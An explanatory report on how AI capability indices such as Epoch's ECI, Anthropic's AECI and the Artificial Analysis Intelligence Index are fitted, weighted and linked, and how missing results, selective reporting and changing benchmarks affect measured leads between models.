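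Something close to this happens in practice. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, a list taken directly from the index's configuration, has 59 entries, more than the 41 benchmarks in Epoch's overview. Four of the 59 are from FrontierMath, with an old and a new version of Tiers 1–3 and an old and a new version of Tier 4. A model with results on several of these has its mathematical ability counted several times. FrontierMath's influence isn't quadrupled for every model, though, because the tiers differ in difficulty and a model may have results on only some of the four.

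The formula also ignores guessing. Its curve starts at 0%, but random answers to four-option questions earn about 25%, as Ho and colleagues note. Educational testers often add a third parameter for this guessing floor, though leaving it out keeps the formula simpler. At the top of the curve, mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. The curve is therefore least reliable near its ends.

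### Fitting the 2025 version

After fixing two values by convention, Ho and colleagues had 253 capabilities, difficulties and slopes to estimate, with about five scores for each.

The computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, so the predicted score is 50% for every model on every benchmark. It subtracts the predictions from the real scores, squares the differences and adds them up. It then adjusts all the values together to reduce this total, and repeats until the total stops shrinking. This usually takes a few seconds at most.

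The total also includes a penalty for large values, called *L² regularization*. Without it, a model with a perfect score on everything would have no finite capability estimate, because a higher value would always fit slightly better. Ho and colleagues chose a mild penalty, with a strength of 0.1, but it still means that the data do not entirely determine the estimates.

The error bars show how far a model's estimated capability can move from its best-fit value before the fitting error rises by 5%. A shorter bar means the data constrain the estimate more tightly. But the 5% threshold is a convention, so the bars don't give the probability that a model's true capability lies inside them, or that one model is better than another.

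#### Would a different curve fit as well?

Ho and colleagues also tried a *clipped linear* curve, which rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% and is flat on either side. It fit the data about as well as the S-curve. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve, and its mean squared error was 0.0095, compared with 0.0098. Both errors correspond to a typical miss of about 10 percentage points. Two other standard measures of fit, AIC and BIC, were slightly better for the S-curve.

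The choice does affect the size of a lead. Suppose two models score 50% and 59% on a benchmark, and two others score 90% and 99%. On the clipped line, the two pairs are equally far apart. On the S-curve, the distance from 90% to 99% is 6.6 times the distance from 50% to 59%, because the odds of a correct answer grow elevenfold for the higher pair and by only 44% for the lower pair. A real fit uses many benchmarks, and models near the top of one are usually in the middle of another, so the difference between the two curves will tend to be much smaller than this. But it won't vanish for models near the top of most benchmarks they were tested on.

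Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this kind of reading. It compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not the same size as the step from 115 to 130, because modeling assumptions set the intervals. The test of the two curves supports this objection, since equal steps on the ECI are equal under the S-curve, but a curve with different steps fits Ho and colleagues' data about as well.

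### Why the zero and the unit are free

Even once the form of the S-curve is chosen, the data don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged.

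For a model at 150 on WeirdML, the original calculation is 0.08 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.368, which gives an expected score of 59%. If the scale moves down by 100, the calculation becomes 0.08 × (50 − 45.4). If the scale doubles instead, it becomes 0.04 × (300 − 290.8). All three products are 0.368. No amount of benchmark data could distinguish the three versions, because they predict the same score in every case.

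Someone therefore has to fix a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's June 2024 version came out at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The ECI puts these two models at 130 and 150, so the 0.84 units between them become 20 points and one old unit is worth about 23.8 points. GPT-4, at 1.60 on the old scale, converts to

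130 + 23.8 × (1.60 − 1.81) = 125.0

which is close to the 126 in the older ECI data.

If one lead is twice as large as another, it stays twice as large whatever zero and unit the scale uses. To help readers interpret the points, Epoch's FAQ relates them to the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. This relationship was observed at that time and is not part of the scale's definition.

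### The Bayesian version

Epoch changed its fitting method on November 4, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Álvarez and Barry (2026) say the reasons were better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. The formula for the expected score is the same, but the calculation treats the scores' deviations from it differently.

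A Bayesian fit produces a range of plausible values for each unknown instead of a single best value. It needs a *prior* for each unknown, which sets how plausible each value is before the data come in, and a *likelihood*, which gives the probability of the observed scores for any set of values of the unknowns. Epoch's current method has five steps.

1. It sets the priors. On the raw scale, any capability or difficulty from −50 to 50 starts out equally plausible. Slopes center on 1, and the fit learns from the data how widely they vary.
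2. It prepares the scores. The likelihood can't handle exact zeros or perfect scores, so anything below 0.1% becomes 0.1% and anything above 99.9% becomes 99.9%.
3. It compares the scores with the formula's predictions, using a *beta distribution*, a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1, to describe how far real scores stray from expected ones.
4. It draws thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels, in proportion to how well each set agrees with the priors and the scores.
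5. It converts every set to the ECI scale by means of the two anchors. A model's published score is its average over all the sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

The biggest change is in the third step. Each benchmark now has its own noise level σ_b, and the standard deviation of a score around its expected value μ is

2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ))

With a noise level of 0.1, the center of Epoch's prior for a typical benchmark, scores typically differ from the expected score by about 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, 6 points when it is 90%, and 2 points when it is 99%. The new method therefore treats a 10-point miss as ordinary in the middle of the range and very large near the top, whereas the 2025 method treated it as equally serious everywhere.

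The priors on slopes and noise are *hierarchical*, meaning that the model estimates their typical values from all the benchmarks together. A benchmark's slope depends almost entirely on its own data when it has many results, but is pulled toward the typical value when it has few. This prevents a few odd scores from producing an extreme slope.

The fourth step is difficult because capability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated. Raising all the difficulties and capabilities together, for example, hardly changes the predictions. Epoch first makes a short pilot run to learn these correlations, then runs four separate chains of 1,000 draws each and checks that they agree. The check matters because separate runs can reach different solutions. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an outside project that rebuilt an earlier Bayesian version by Barry and extended it to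 four kinds of ability, found that four of its ten runs settled on a second solution. Such a split is less likely in Epoch's fit because it has only one kind of ability.

#### What the intervals can show about a gap

The intervals describe a model's position relative to the two anchors, whose scores are fixed and so have no uncertainty. Intervals are often a few points wide. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1 with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, and o1-mini a score of 136.6 with an interval from 133.0 to 138.0.

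The draws are a better way to judge the gap between two models than comparing their intervals by eye. If the fit gets the difficulty of a benchmark both models took slightly wrong, the error moves both capability estimates in the same direction and mostly cancels in the difference. Each draw contains both models, so comparing them within each draw accounts for this shared error. The probability that model A is more capable than model B is the share of draws in which A's value is higher.

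Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These percentages express confidence that GPT-6 Astra is ahead, not the size of its lead, so a small gap can have a higher probability than a large one if it is measured more precisely. They are also calculated assuming that the formula is correct, including its treatment of capability as a single quantity.

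#### Did the change move any leads?

Bogaart and colleagues found that scores moved by only about one ECI point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, and that no frontier model's score changed notably. If two models' scores each moved by one point, the gap between them could stay the same or change by two points, depending on whether they moved in the same direction. Either way, the effect is probably small compared with the 8-point average gap between the best proprietary and open-weight models since January.

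The switch to the new method could matter more at the very top of the ranking. On October 23, before the switch, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place. The 72% figure came out less than three weeks later. The two reports are compatible, since models with the same rounded score can still have unequal chances of being ahead. New benchmark results may also have arrived in between, so the new method didn't necessarily cause any change in their order.

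### How the fit weights benchmarks

Epoch's FAQ states that the ECI gives more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal. The formulas can be used to estimate how much more.

Start with one benchmark whose difficulty, slope and noise are known. Near an expected score of μ, one extra point of capability raises the expected score by αμ(1 − μ). Dividing the noise in the score by this rate gives the uncertainty in capability:

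2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)) / (αμ(1 − μ)) = 2σ_b / (α√(μ(1 − μ)))

Information is one divided by the square of the uncertainty, so the benchmark carries information of about

α²μ(1 − μ) / (4σ_b²)

This is the formula for an exam question, a²P(1 − P), multiplied by 1/(4σ_b²). A benchmark with a noise level of 0.1 therefore counts as much as 25 identical exam questions, and one with a noise level of 0.05 counts as much as 100, regardless of how many questions each has.

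If WeirdML and ARC-AGI had the same noise and a model had an expected score of 50% on both, only their slopes (0.08 and 0.21) would differ. ARC-AGI would then provide (0.21/0.08)², or about 6.9, times as much information about the model's capability, and its score would get 87% of the weight in a combined estimate. With noise of 0.1, the standard error of the capability estimate would be about 5 ECI points using WeirdML alone, 1.9 using ARC-AGI alone, and 1.8 using both.

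These weights can separate models that tie on a plain average. Suppose one model scores 70% on WeirdML and 50% on ARC-AGI, while another scores 50% on WeirdML and 70% on ARC-AGI. Both average 60%, but with equal noise and no other benchmarks, the first would score about 147 on the ECI and the second about 149. This two-point gap would come entirely from the implicit weights, and it is larger than the average change from Epoch's new fitting method.

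Noise can reverse the order of benchmarks' influence. WeirdML would match ARC-AGI if its noise level were 0.038 instead of 0.1. In Epoch's model, "noise" includes both luck on a limited set of questions and every other way an AI model does better or worse on a benchmark than its general capability would predict. If a benchmark tests an ability that few others test, AI models' scores on it will differ greatly from the prediction, and the fit will give it a high noise level, a low slope or both. The benchmark will then have little influence, even if the ability is important and the benchmark measures it well.

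The main argument against calling these weights objective is that they depend on which benchmarks are included. A set made up mostly of maths and coding benchmarks defines general capability largely as whatever those benchmarks share, so new maths and coding benchmarks will appear to carry a strong signal. Epoch acknowledges in its FAQ that highly specialized models may get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their own field.

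Like the results of rank-based methods, the estimates also depend on models outside the comparison. A new model's results can change the estimated difficulties and slopes, and therefore the scores of models that have not been retested. Epoch's FAQ describes these shifts as slight.

#### Scores near 0% and 100%

The weights change as models improve. The 2025 least-squares method had no separate noise levels, so a benchmark's information about capability was proportional to α²μ²(1 − μ)². The factor μ(1 − μ) shrinks as the expected score μ approaches 0 or 1, and squaring it makes the drop steeper. The table gives a benchmark's influence at different expected scores as a share of its influence at 50%.

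| Expected score | Least squares | Current noise model (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 56% | 75% |
| 90% | 13% | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 4% |

Both methods reduce the influence of saturated benchmarks, but least squares reduces it much more abruptly. For models above about 157 on the ECI, least squares would give WeirdML more influence than ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, but it would have less influence because these models' expected scores on it would already be above 90%.

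For the same reason, the FAQ's statement that harder benchmarks are more informative about general capability is true for strong models but not for weak ones. A benchmark's difficulty affects how informative it is only by changing the model's expected score.

The approximation for the current method works well for mid-range expected scores but poorly near 0% and 100%. At a noise level of 0.1, the exact information from the beta distribution is about a sixth higher than the approximation at an expected score of 90%, and about four times as high at 99%. This is because the beta likelihood depends on the log-odds, which change very quickly near 100%.

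The treatment of perfect scores can therefore matter a lot, as Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, two weeks after the switch. Epoch records a perfect score as 99.9%, which has log-odds of 6.9, whereas 99.99% would have log-odds of 9.2. For a model with an expected score of 90% and a noise level of 0.1, using 99.99% would increase the perfect score's upward pull on the capability estimate by about half, although the recorded score would change by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Under least squares, the pull would increase by about 1%. Perfect scores are most likely among the leading models, so an arbitrary cutoff could affect the leads that attract the most attention. The effect on a model's final score would depend on its other results and on how many perfect scores it has.

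#### Splitting a benchmark under the new method

Separate noise levels also change the splitting problem. If all the noise in a benchmark came from its limited number of questions, splitting it in half would give each half twice the variance and half the information. Together, the halves would have the same influence as the original benchmark.

But a model that is unusually good at maths will probably score higher than the fit predicts on both halves of a maths benchmark. Splitting the benchmark doesn't reduce this kind of noise, and the fit treats the two halves as independent evidence even though the same noise affects both. If all the noise were of this kind, splitting would still double the benchmark's influence. The current method therefore solves the problem for sampling error but not for specialization, which is probably the larger source of noise in benchmarks with thousands of questions.

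### What results on single questions add

Ho and colleagues consider question-level data a promising next step, and several groups have fitted item response models to such data from language models. These models give every question its own difficulty and slope, so 200 questions provide the same information whether someone publishes them as one benchmark or two.

Question-level data also make it possible to test models with fewer questions. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo et al., 2024) used item response models to choose about 100 MMLU questions that could substitute for the full test. So few can be enough because, by the information formula, a question that almost every model gets right, or almost every model gets wrong, adds very little information. An *adaptive* test chooses each new question to suit the current estimate of a model's ability, so that the model's chance of success stays near 50%.

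Such tests require question difficulties in advance, which are usually found by giving every question to many models. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong and colleagues trained a model to predict a question's difficulty from its content, so adding new questions takes less testing. The method also addresses a weakness of the common shortcut of testing on a random subset, where a model can look better because its questions were easier.

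*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou et al., 2025) uses question-level estimates to examine the benchmarks themselves, and finds shortcomings in how well current ones measure ability. Such estimates can reveal many defects that an average score hides. For example, if strong models fail a question more often than weak ones do, the question has a negative slope, most likely because its answer key is wrong or ambiguous. In a whole-benchmark fit, bad questions only make the benchmark look a little noisier or less steep.

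Question-level fitting creates a weighting problem for comparisons between developers. If every question counts as independent evidence, longer benchmarks have more influence. With similar slopes and success rates, AA-Omniscience's 3,000 questions would provide 75 times as much information as the 40 in the hard subset of CritPt, and few people would say its subject is 75 times as important. The 3,000 factual questions are also not independent, since a model with an unusually good memory will do better than expected on most of them. Treating them as independent would make the error bars far too narrow.

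Testing specialists can reduce this problem by grouping related questions and estimating what each group has in common. This again requires deciding which questions belong together. It also requires detailed results from every model, which outside researchers often can't get because developers publish only totals or benchmark makers keep the questions private to prevent cheating. For now, a question-level index would have to leave out many of the benchmarks that give the ECI its range.

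## Missing results and how indices deal with them

Most models have no score on most benchmarks. In the 2025 dataset behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the average model had scores on about seven of the 38 benchmarks, even after Ho and colleagues removed every model with three or fewer.

Results are missing because few people run a 2023 model on benchmarks released since, testing costs money, and developers choose which of their own results to publish. Artificial Analysis deals with this by running every benchmark in its Intelligence Index itself. Epoch AI leaves the missing results blank and uses the benchmarks that models have in common to place all the models on one scale.

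### Running every test on every model

A weighted average needs a score for every benchmark. Averaging whatever scores are available doesn't work, because benchmarks differ so much in difficulty. Mistral Large 4's four category scores average about 26. If its lowest score, 13.0 in science, were missing, the other three would average 30.4, more than four points higher. Counting the missing score as zero would instead lower the average to 22.8.

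Running every test avoids this problem and also stops developers from choosing which results count, but it is expensive. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback)* page, the model wrote 275 million tokens (the word fragments that developers charge for) while taking the index's tests. At the list price of $40 per million, that output cost $11,000. The model also read 28.3 billion tokens, which would add at least $4,500 even if all qualified for the 98% discount on repeated text.

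When an index changes its set of benchmarks, scores go missing again because every model has to be run on the new ones. On November 2, shortly after version 5 of the index came out, Raschka's gallery of model designs had 87 entries with a page on Artificial Analysis' site, but only 15 of those had a version 5.0 total. The newest models tend to get their scores first, so the gaps harm comparisons with older models more than a ranking of the current leaders.

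Some of the published totals are also estimates. Artificial Analysis may show an estimate on a model's page until it finishes its own evaluation, and Raschka's gallery copies that estimate. Researchers who have used the company's data have had trouble telling which scores are estimates and how the company produced them. Estimates have been most common for older models, so they most affect the early part of a progress chart.

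#### Questions that a model refuses to answer

Even a finished test can lack results for some questions. If a question still fails after 30 retries, staff at Artificial Analysis review it by hand, and the company doesn't publish results affected by persistent technical failures. If every available service for a proprietary model blocks a question, the model may lose the points, though the company says this effect is not material.

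Missing results could matter for a model with strict safety filters. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when evaluators tested that model through its API, prompts that triggered the filters got no answer. Evaluators could count the task as a failure or turn on a *fallback*, which sent the prompt to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in the version of its Intelligence Index then in use.

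Suppose those tasks carried 8% of the index's weight and the older model solved half of them. Counting its answers would then make the score four points higher than counting the refusals as failures, which is a third of the 12-point lead that Claude Opus 5.5 had over Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The higher score is for two models working together, which is what customers with the fallback get. The lower score treats a refusal as an inability, and neither score measures what Claude Fable 5 could have done on the blocked tasks.

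Claude Fable 5.2's index score of 65 is the highest of any model on its page. The "Default Fallback" label there means that the score includes fallback answers. The share of fallback answers may well differ from its predecessor's.

### Linking models that took different tests

Epoch's approach needs far fewer results. Suppose model X scores 70% on benchmark P, and model Z scores 40% on benchmark Q. Neither has a score on the other's benchmark, but a third model, Y, scored 50% on P and 20% on Q. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, the item response formula converts each score into the distance between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty.

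1. On P, X is 8.5 points above the difficulty and Y is level with it, so X is 8.5 points ahead of Y.
2. On Q, Z is 4.1 points below the difficulty and Y is 13.9 points below it, so Z is 9.8 points ahead of Y.
3. Z is therefore 1.3 points ahead of X, although its score was 30 percentage points lower.

This is *linking*, which means placing benchmarks taken by different models on one scale using the models they have in common. The result depends heavily on Y. If Y had been unusually good at the kind of task in Q and had scored 30% on it instead of 20%, Q would have looked easier, and Z would have been only 4.4 points ahead of Y. That change in Y's score alone would have reversed the order of X and Z, putting X ahead by 4.1 points.

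More shared models make the link more reliable because their individual strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out. If the errors are independent, the typical error with 25 shared models like Y is one fifth as large as with one.

#### When the table falls into two parts

The scores form a graph in which each model and each benchmark is a dot, and each score is a line between a model and a benchmark. Two models can be compared only if a path of lines connects them. If one group of models and benchmarks has no line to the rest, adding 20 points to every capability and difficulty in that group changes none of the predictions. Each group's scale therefore has its own arbitrary zero and unit.

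The software would produce scores anyway. In the 2025 method, the penalty on large values would pull both groups toward the same middle. A group of weak old models could then score about as high as a group of strong new ones, even though the data wouldn't support that result. Epoch's current method starts with flat priors on capability and difficulty, so the distance between the groups would remain undetermined. The models in the group without the anchors would get very wide intervals, so readers could at least see that those scores are uncertain.

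Real data are rarely split completely, but two groups may be joined by only a few common results. If models in both groups were tested on the same benchmark, its difficulty and slope fix the second group's zero and unit relative to the first's. A single model tested on benchmarks in both groups fixes only the zero, because its capability is its only parameter. All the gaps within the second group could still stretch or shrink together, unless the priors or the penalty on slopes prevent this. Two shared models of different capability fix both the zero and the unit. For the same reason, Ho and colleagues could anchor their scale with a single benchmark, while the ECI needs two models.

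When few shared results link two groups of models, an error in that link shifts every model in a group by a similar amount. This barely affects leads within each group but makes every lead between the groups wrong. It would be a serious problem if, for example, one developer's models had mostly been tested on one set of benchmarks and its rivals' models on another.

Ho and colleagues say the main practical constraint on their method is that it needs enough models per benchmark and enough overlap between benchmarks. The benchmarks that Epoch runs itself provide much of this overlap, because Epoch tests many of the same models on a large share of them. The team also left out systems built for a single benchmark, such as the many coding agents tuned for SWE-bench Verified. These systems seldom have other results to link them to the rest of the data, and their score on that one benchmark would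 exaggerate their general capability.

#### New benchmarks that almost no model can do

A very hard benchmark can have plenty of results and still be badly linked. A model that scores 2% on a benchmark is about 39 points below the benchmark's difficulty if the slope is 0.1, but only about 19 points below if the slope is 0.2. When every model scores close to zero, it is impossible to tell from the data whether the benchmark is extremely hard or is less hard with a steeper slope.

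The errors also tend to go in one direction, toward overestimating difficulty. For the model that scored 2%, again with a slope of 0.1, a fit that puts the difficulty 20 points too high predicts a score of 0.3%, which is off by less than 2 percentage points. A fit that puts it 20 points too low predicts 13%, which is off by 11. Least squares penalizes the second error about 40 times as heavily, so it rules out low difficulties much more firmly than high ones. Ho and colleagues think the difficulties of their newest benchmarks are probably somewhat overestimated for this kind of reason, and the error bars on those difficulties are wide.

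The first model to do well on a new benchmark is usually from the leading developer. Its score could be high because the model is very capable or because the benchmark is easier than it looked, and only the model's other results can help separate the two explanations. Those results help least when the model already scores near the maximum on older benchmarks. The developer's estimated lead may therefore be too large at first and shrink once other models get middling scores on the new benchmark.

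### Why it matters which results are missing

Statisticians distinguish between two kinds of missing results. A result is *missing at random* if, given the observed results, the chance that it is missing doesn't depend on what the score would have been. It is *missing not at random* if that chance still depends on the score.

A result can be missing at random even when testers deliberately skip the test, for example because a weak model's other scores make failure on a hard benchmark almost certain. If a developer runs ten benchmarks and publishes only the six that went well, the other four results are missing not at random.

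An item response fit like Epoch's assumes that results are missing at random. It uses only the available scores, so it treats a benchmark that a developer ran but didn't report the same as one that nobody ran. Ho and colleagues' simulations, which tested whether the method could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress, made the same assumption by giving each simulated model a random quarter of the benchmarks. They therefore don't show how well the method handles selective reporting.

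#### An example of selective reporting

Suppose a follower's model has a true capability of 150. Its developer runs four benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. The model's expected score is 50% on each, but its actual scores vary because of luck and uneven skills.

| Score | Capability that this score alone implies |
|---|---|
| 60% | 154.1 |
| 55% | 152.0 |
| 45% | 148.0 |
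| 40% | 145.9 |

With all four scores, the fit gives the correct estimate, 150. If the developer publishes only the best two, which average 57.5%, the estimate rises to 153. If the leading model is at 158 and its developer has published everything, its 8-point lead looks like a 5-point lead. The two published scores also agree better than the full set does, so a reader can't tell from them that there is a problem.

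The scatter in this example is realistic, since it is close to the 10 percentage points in Epoch's prior for a typical benchmark. A developer who published the better half of a long list of such results would raise the average by about 8 percentage points, or 3.2 capability points at this slope. The same selection raises the estimate less on steeper benchmarks; with a slope of 0.2, the two published scores in the example would raise it by only 1.5 points.

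If the leader's developer is equally selective, both models gain about three points and the gap stays the same. Selective reporting distorts a lead only when one developer is more selective than the other, and it could exaggerate the lead as easily as hide it. When many developers publish only their good scores on a benchmark, the benchmark looks easier than it is, so a model with complete results from independent testers looks weaker.

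It is hard to tell from the published scores how common this is, since the evidence would be in the unpublished ones. Ho and colleagues found no statistically significant sign of it when they compared benchmarks that developers report with ones they don't.

### The safeguards and what they cost

#### Results that developers don't control

Epoch AI acknowledges in its FAQ that developers may cherry-pick the evaluations they report. It therefore runs some benchmarks itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether they are good or bad.

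These results reduce the bias but don't remove it. If Epoch adds two results of its own, both 50%, to the follower's two published scores, the estimate falls from 153 to 151.5. With eight such results, it would fall to 150.6. The more outside results a model has, the less its score depends on what its developer chose to publish.

Epoch limits its independent, in-house testing to benchmarks that are easy to run. The 2025 dataset had five of these: FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified. Three test maths, one science and one coding, so the most consistent results came from a narrow range of subjects. Outside leaderboards cover a much wider range, so adding their results reduces the error from narrow coverage. However, they generally don't use the same *scaffold* (the software that lets a model use tools and take several steps) for every model on a benchmark,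 which introduces another source of error.

Epoch also has to leave out some independent evidence. Its formula needs scores between 0 and 1, so it can't use leaderboards that publish Elo ratings, such as WebDev Arena.

#### A minimum number of useful scores

Epoch AI includes a model in the ECI only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. The 2025 paper required four scores of any size, so a model with four zeros would have qualified, although we can learn very little about a model's capability from zeros.

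Scores between 10% and 90% cover a wide range of capabilities. For a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, they correspond to capabilities up to 22 points above or below the benchmark's difficulty. The distance is about 27 points for WeirdML, which has a shallower slope, and about 10 for ARC-AGI, which has a steeper one. A model qualifies if it has scores on at least four benchmarks whose difficulty is roughly this close to its capability.

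Models that pass the test keep all their scores, including those near 0% and 100%. Deleting those scores would leave data missing not at random. For example, two equally able models with an expected score of 10% on a benchmark might get 12% and 8% by chance. An index that discarded everything under 10% would keep only the 12%, so weak models would look better than they are.

Epoch's indices for single subjects, such as maths, use a different threshold. A model needs scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the subject. Some models have enough results for the general index but too few for any of the subject indices.

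The main drawback of such rules is that they leave out models. Even a very good new model has no ECI score if it has only three useful scores. Epoch says it is most likely trying to get more results for any notable model that is missing. Until it does, an older and weaker model may represent that developer in the ranking, which makes the developer look further behind than it is. Well-known models attract testers quickly, so this probably affects small developers more than large ones. The rule also can't prevent cherry-picking, because a developer can still publish four flattering scores between 10% and 90%.

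#### How much overlap is enough

Ho and colleagues tested the effect of lowering their minimum number of scores per model to three. The estimated capabilities looked very similar overall, but there were more outliers, meaning models whose estimated capability was much higher or lower than expected.

This result is more reassuring about long-term trends, which average over many models, than about leads. A lead depends on only two models, and either could be one of the outliers. New models are the most likely to have few scores, and they are also the ones people most want to compare. The test also doesn't address selective reporting, because it changed how many scores a model needed but still used only scores that someone had chosen to publish.

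#### Taking the best score across settings

Many models have several effort settings, and testers don't always use the same one. The choice can change a score considerably. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the Intelligence Index, for example, differ by up to 14 points between settings. When Ho and colleagues found results for the same model under different settings, they kept the highest, which prevents a model from looking weak only because somebody tested it at low effort.

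The drawback of using the highest of several results is that it is partly due to luck. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 50% under each of four settings on a 100-question benchmark. Chance gives each result a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so the best of the four will average about 55%. At a slope of 0.1, those extra 5 percentage points raise the model's capability estimate by two points. A rival model tested under only one setting gets no such increase.

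Keeping the best result on each benchmark can also combine settings that nobody could use at the same time, such as a long-thinking mode on maths and a faster one on a test where long thinking lowers the score. Anthropic avoids this in its version of the index by treating each configuration as a separate model. It then plots progress using the configuration with the highest overall score. This choice still favors models with many settings, but only slightly, because luck on hundreds of questions from different benchmarks mostly averages out.

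### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic described its version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic uses the AECI to check whether its models are improving faster than before.

The AECI starts from Epoch's code and the item response fit from the 2025 paper. Most of its models come from Epoch's public data, but most of its benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. Few outside models have been run on these benchmarks, so other companies' models have mostly public scores, while Anthropic's models have both public and internal ones. This is close to the case of two groups of models connected by few shared results.

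Anthropic fits both parts of the data together on one difficulty scale. But it describes the link between them as sparse, and so warns against comparing AECI scores directly with public ECI scores. The warning is easy to overlook because the two scales use similar numbers, and both put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. The sparse link also makes the AECI much better suited to comparing Claude models with each other than to measuring Anthropic's lead over other developers, because an error in the link would directly change the measured lead but barely affect comparisons between Claude models.

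The scores are uncertain even for Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives these values for three recent models.

| Model | AECI | 95% interval | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.7 | 157.4 to 167.1 | 64 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.5 | 156.3 to 165.5 | 97 |

The last column is presumably the number of benchmark results behind each score. The intervals widen as this number falls, as expected, from 9.2 points for Claude Mythos 5 to 10.8 for Claude Mythos 5.1. Each is several times wider than the 2.5-point gap between the highest and lowest scores in the table. The scores also change between reports because Anthropic adds evaluations and repeats the whole fit each time, although it says these shifts are well within the error bars.

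All three intervals extend about twice as far above the score as below it, probably because hard benchmarks are scarce. Anthropic had described this shortage in April, when most of the benchmarks in its dataset were below Claude Mythos Preview's level. High scores on easy benchmarks set a lower limit on a model's capability but provide little information about how much higher it might be.

Anthropic gets the intervals by repeating the fit 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the range that covers 95% of the results. This probably understates the uncertainty, because any two of these sets share most of their benchmarks and so give similar results. For an ordinary average, the spread across such sets is only half the usual standard error.

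Random subsets also can't reveal a bias that affects the whole collection. Anthropic uses the capability benchmarks it regularly tracks and acknowledges that this is itself a selection. It names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable choice could give more or less weight to Claude Mythos Preview's strengths.

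## Keeping one scale while the tests change

An index that runs for years has to compare models across generations of tests. Its makers usually replace a test because models have saturated it. They also replace tests whose questions have leaked into training data, since a model can then score well from memory. Other tests become outdated as people give AI different kinds of work. Competition maths problems, for example, are a poor test of an agent that writes software for hours.

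With a weighted average, replacing a test changes the scores of models that haven't changed. If a model scores 90% on a benchmark with a weight of 10%, and 20% on the harder benchmark that replaces it, its index score falls by seven points.

### The Intelligence Index from version 3.0 to 5.0.1

Artificial Analysis publishes a version history of its Intelligence Index that goes back to January 2024. These are the main revisions since September 2025.

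| Version | From | Added or upgraded | Removed | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | September 2025 | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom (customer support) | – | 73 at the end of 2025 |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | GDPval-AA (professional tasks), AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice knowledge), LiveCodeBench (programming), AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 50 at launch |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking (customer support) | IFBench (following instructions) | 60 at launch |
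| 4.2 | September 2026 | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond | – |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | τ³-Banking | 53 at launch |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | GDPval-AA, SciCode (scientific programming), AA-LCR (long documents) | 58 at launch |

Version 5.0.1, in November, only regraded CritPt v2 after its makers improved the grading.

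The clearest break came in January. Under version 3.0, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro shared first place with 73, according to the news site Aigazine. GPT-5.2 itself had not changed and was still first under version 4.0, but its score was 50 in most reports and 51 in *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.

Later drops are less visible because new models kept raising the top score. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 when Artificial Analysis announced version 4.1 in June and 50 under version 4.3 in September. datamager, a blogger who built an alternative index from the company's data, found that the top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later, even though the best models had clearly improved.

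Old scores can't be converted into new ones by adding the same number to each, or multiplying each by the same number, because models don't all move in the same direction. GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 under version 4.3 to 57 under version 5.0, while GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, fell from at least 42 to 32. These differing changes are also why the gap between proprietary and open-weight models widened.

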